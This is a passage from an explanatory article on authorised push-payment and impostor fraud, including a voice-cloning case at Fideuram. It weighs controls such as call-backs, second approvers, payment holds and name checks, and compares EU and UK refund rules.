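This kind of fraud is older than voice cloning. Il Giornale compares the case with a fraud that came to light in 2019, in which the engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost €18 million to callers who posed as executives and a lawyer in staged conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. Cloning lets criminals imitate the voice of somebody the victim knows. In early 2025 the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million after hearing what he took to be the voice of Guido Crosetto, the Italian defence minister, asking for ransom money for kidnapped journalists. ANSA's *Two probed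 over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported that investigators found the money in a Dutch account and blocked it.

### The right person gave the order

Stronger identity checks on Molesini would not have stopped the transfers. He could have signed in with a passkey, shown his passport at a counter and passed a voice check, because he really was the chairman. If a phone had shown him each amount and recipient for approval, they would have matched the details he had already read in the emails. A synthetic speech detector on the bank's customer lines would not have caught the cloned voice, because the fraudsters used it to speak to Molesini, not to the call centre.

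The supposed Messina was the person who needed authenticating. If Intesa's rules had required its chief executive to sign any such request with a key, an unsigned WhatsApp message would have carried no authority, however convincing the lawyer sounded.

Ordinary customers are in the same position when a caller posing as their bank persuades them to approve a transfer of their savings to a "safe" account, as some Swedish customers have done with BankID.

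Authorised fraud also takes far more money than impersonation of customers by phone. UK Finance put British losses from authorised fraud at about £451 million in 2024, some 57 times what criminals took through telephone banking in 2025. As banks make credentials harder to steal, criminals have more reason to persuade the people who hold them to make the payments.

### Calling back and asking a second person

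In a *call-back*, the payer rings the person who supposedly made the request on a number the payer already had, not one from the suspicious message. If Molesini had rung Messina on a number from Intesa's own directory, the call would probably have stopped the fraud.

Most of the evidence for call-backs comes from individual cases, which do not give a success rate. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got WhatsApp messages and then a call in the cloned voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The answer to this knowledge question was in two people's memories, not in a credit file. A call-back to a known number also tests whether the caller is genuine, but it does not rely on anyone's presence of mind.

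Criminals can divert a call-back with a SIM swap, or discourage it by insisting on secrecy. A junior employee may also be embarrassed to ask the chief executive whether an order is genuine. A fixed rule requiring a call-back for every large payment to a new recipient removes that embarrassment. Bank customers can make a similar check by hanging up and dialling the number on their card. In Britain they can dial 159, which connects them to most of the large banks.

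Many companies also require a second person to approve a large payment. The value of this depends on how independently the second person judges the request:

chance that both approve = *p* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the criminals deceive the first person, and *r* is the chance that the second person approves the request if the first has been deceived. If *p* is 20% and the second person judges the request independently, with the same 20% chance of being deceived, the fraud succeeds 4% of the time. If the second person instead follows the first 90% of the time, the fraud succeeds 18% of the time.

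At Fideuram, the finance director was a second person in the chain but acted on the chairman's instruction. An approver who reports to the requester and sees only what the requester has seen adds little protection. A better approver would be someone outside the chain of command who must contact the supposed requester personally. Even then, cheap automated callers can try to deceive both approvers at once.

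### Delays, limits and name checks

A delay gives the victim time to have doubts or speak to someone else, and gives the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than normal if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

Holding a transfer loses little interest compared with the money at risk. At 2% a year, holding €95 million for one day costs about €5,200, so the missing €36 million equals the interest lost on roughly 6,900 such holds. The bigger drawback is that a delay might spoil a genuine deal, and criminals exploit this by inventing a deadline.

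Fideuram's experience supports acting early, since the biggest recovery came from money that a Chinese bank could still block. None of the reports gives the time between the transfers and the alarm, so it is unclear whether a one-day hold would have saved all the money. In Singapore and Sweden, average losses fell around the time that banks introduced holds and other transfer controls, but several measures changed at the same time. Delays work less well against investment and romance scams, in which the criminal may have been talking to the victim for months and can wait another three days.

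Limits reduce the damage before anyone becomes suspicious. A cap on each transfer does little if the criminal can request ten of them, so the cap has to cover the total sent to new recipients over a period. If Fideuram had limited that total to €10 million a day and noticed the fraud after two days, it could have lost at most €20 million. Wider exceptions for senior people make the limit less effective against a criminal who deceives one of them.

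Banks in many countries also compare the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account. This catches false invoices that use a builder's name but somebody else's account number. SurePay, which sells the Dutch version of the check, has claimed that invoice fraud fell by around 80% after the check was introduced, but this is the type of fraud the check suits best.

Checking that the payee's name matches the account would probably not have stopped the Fideuram transfers, because the forged emails gave the companies' names along with their accounts. A match shows that the account belongs to the named company, but not that the company is owed the money. When the names do not match, a criminal on the phone can tell the customer to ignore the warning. Under the EU's planned payment rules, banks will have to offer the check free on all credit transfers, according to Clifford Chance's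 *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

### Who bears the loss

The Fideuram money came from the bank's own treasury, so the bank had no customer to repay. When customers lose money, repayment often depends, as in Sweden, on whether they authorised the payment.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish customer who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website, after which a criminal transferred about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. On 15 October the court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it suspects gross negligence. The bank can then seek the money back from the customer, but it has to prove the negligence. It can withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

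If the criminal had talked her into making the same transfer herself, that right would not have applied. Britain closed much of this gap on 7 October 2024, when its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks, in most cases, to repay victims of authorised fraud within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for payments between British accounts.

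The regulator reported that in the first nine months victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, or about £112 million. The 88% excludes payments abroad and money that customers moved to their own cryptocurrency wallets before sending it to a criminal. Previously, a victim's chances of getting money back depended heavily on their bank. In 2022 TSB returned 91% of what its customers lost, while Allied Irish Bank returned 10%.

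The rule's effect on fraud itself is less clear. In UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2025, cases of authorised fraud fell by about 8% from a year earlier, but losses rose by about 12% to £257.5 million. The average loss therefore rose by more than a fifth. Larger investment scams accounted for much of the increase, so the totals do not show the rule's own effect.

The EU has chosen a narrower refund, mainly for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. Under the deal that Parliament and member states reached in November 2025, banks must fully repay those who report the fraud to the police and to their bank, according to PYMNTS. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that banks would have 15 business days to do so, with some conditions. The deal also extends the ordinary protection for unauthorised payments to transactions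 that a fraudster starts or alters, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*.

| What happened | EU, December 2026 | EU, under the planned rules | Britain, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal pays with stolen login details | Bank refunds at once and may later reclaim | Bank refunds | Bank refunds |
| A false "bank" caller persuades the customer to pay | No general right to a refund | Full refund, with conditions | Refund up to £85,000 |
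| Another lie, such as a false investment, persuades the customer to pay | No general right to a refund | Refund only if the bank failed in its own duties | Refund up to £85,000 |
| An impostor deceives an executive of a large company | Company bears the loss | Company bears the loss | Company bears the loss |

The EU's planned rules are not yet law. National governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December. The regulation enters into force within 20 days of publication, and most of it applies 21 months later, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If the EU publishes it around the turn of the year, banks will have to start paying these refunds in about October or November 2028.

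### Does a right to refunds make banks careful and customers careless?

Supporters of refunds, like the Swedish homeowners' lawyer, argue that banks will pay for better controls only if fraud costs them money. Suppose a new screening system costs a bank £6 million a year and prevents £10 million of authorised fraud. The bank would lose £6 million by installing it if customers bore all the fraud losses, but gain £4 million if the bank bore them.

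Under Britain's equal split, which falls between the two, the sending bank would save only £5 million, so the savings alone would still not justify buying the system. But the split also makes the receiving bank pay, which gives it a reason to find and close the accounts that criminals use to collect money. Before October 2024 it had little financial reason to do so, although it was often the only bank that could see money arriving from several strangers and leaving within minutes.

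Liability can also lead banks to stop too many payments if they must pay for every fraud they miss but not for the genuine house purchases they delay. Under the EU's planned rules, online platforms will owe money to banks that have refunded victims if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

The opposing argument is that customers who expect a refund will take less care. Suppose one request in 1,000 is false and the sum at stake is £3,000. A call-back that would expose the fraud is worth £3 on average to a customer who bears the whole loss, but only 10p to one who loses only Britain's £100 deduction. On this reasoning, some customers will stop checking, and a few may invent frauds or take part in them to claim the refund.

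The evidence so far does not show that refunds make customers much more careless. British cases fell in the first half of 2025, though other causes could have hidden an increase due to carelessness. TSB has promised to refund innocent fraud victims since 2019 and has said that it saw no sign of customers becoming careless. Claiming is also unpleasant, because victims have to admit to a stranger that they were fooled and cannot be sure that the bank will pay.

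The EU court's approach to unauthorised payments gives customers some reason to be careful, because they get their money back at once but may have to return it if the bank proves gross negligence. Few banks are likely to sue over €700, so the risk of having to repay matters mainly for large sums.

Both arguments assume that someone who stands to lose money will be careful enough to avoid the fraud. Criminals got €95 million out of Fideuram even though the bank bore the loss itself, its chairman had spent a career in private banking, and no refund rule had made him or the bank less careful.
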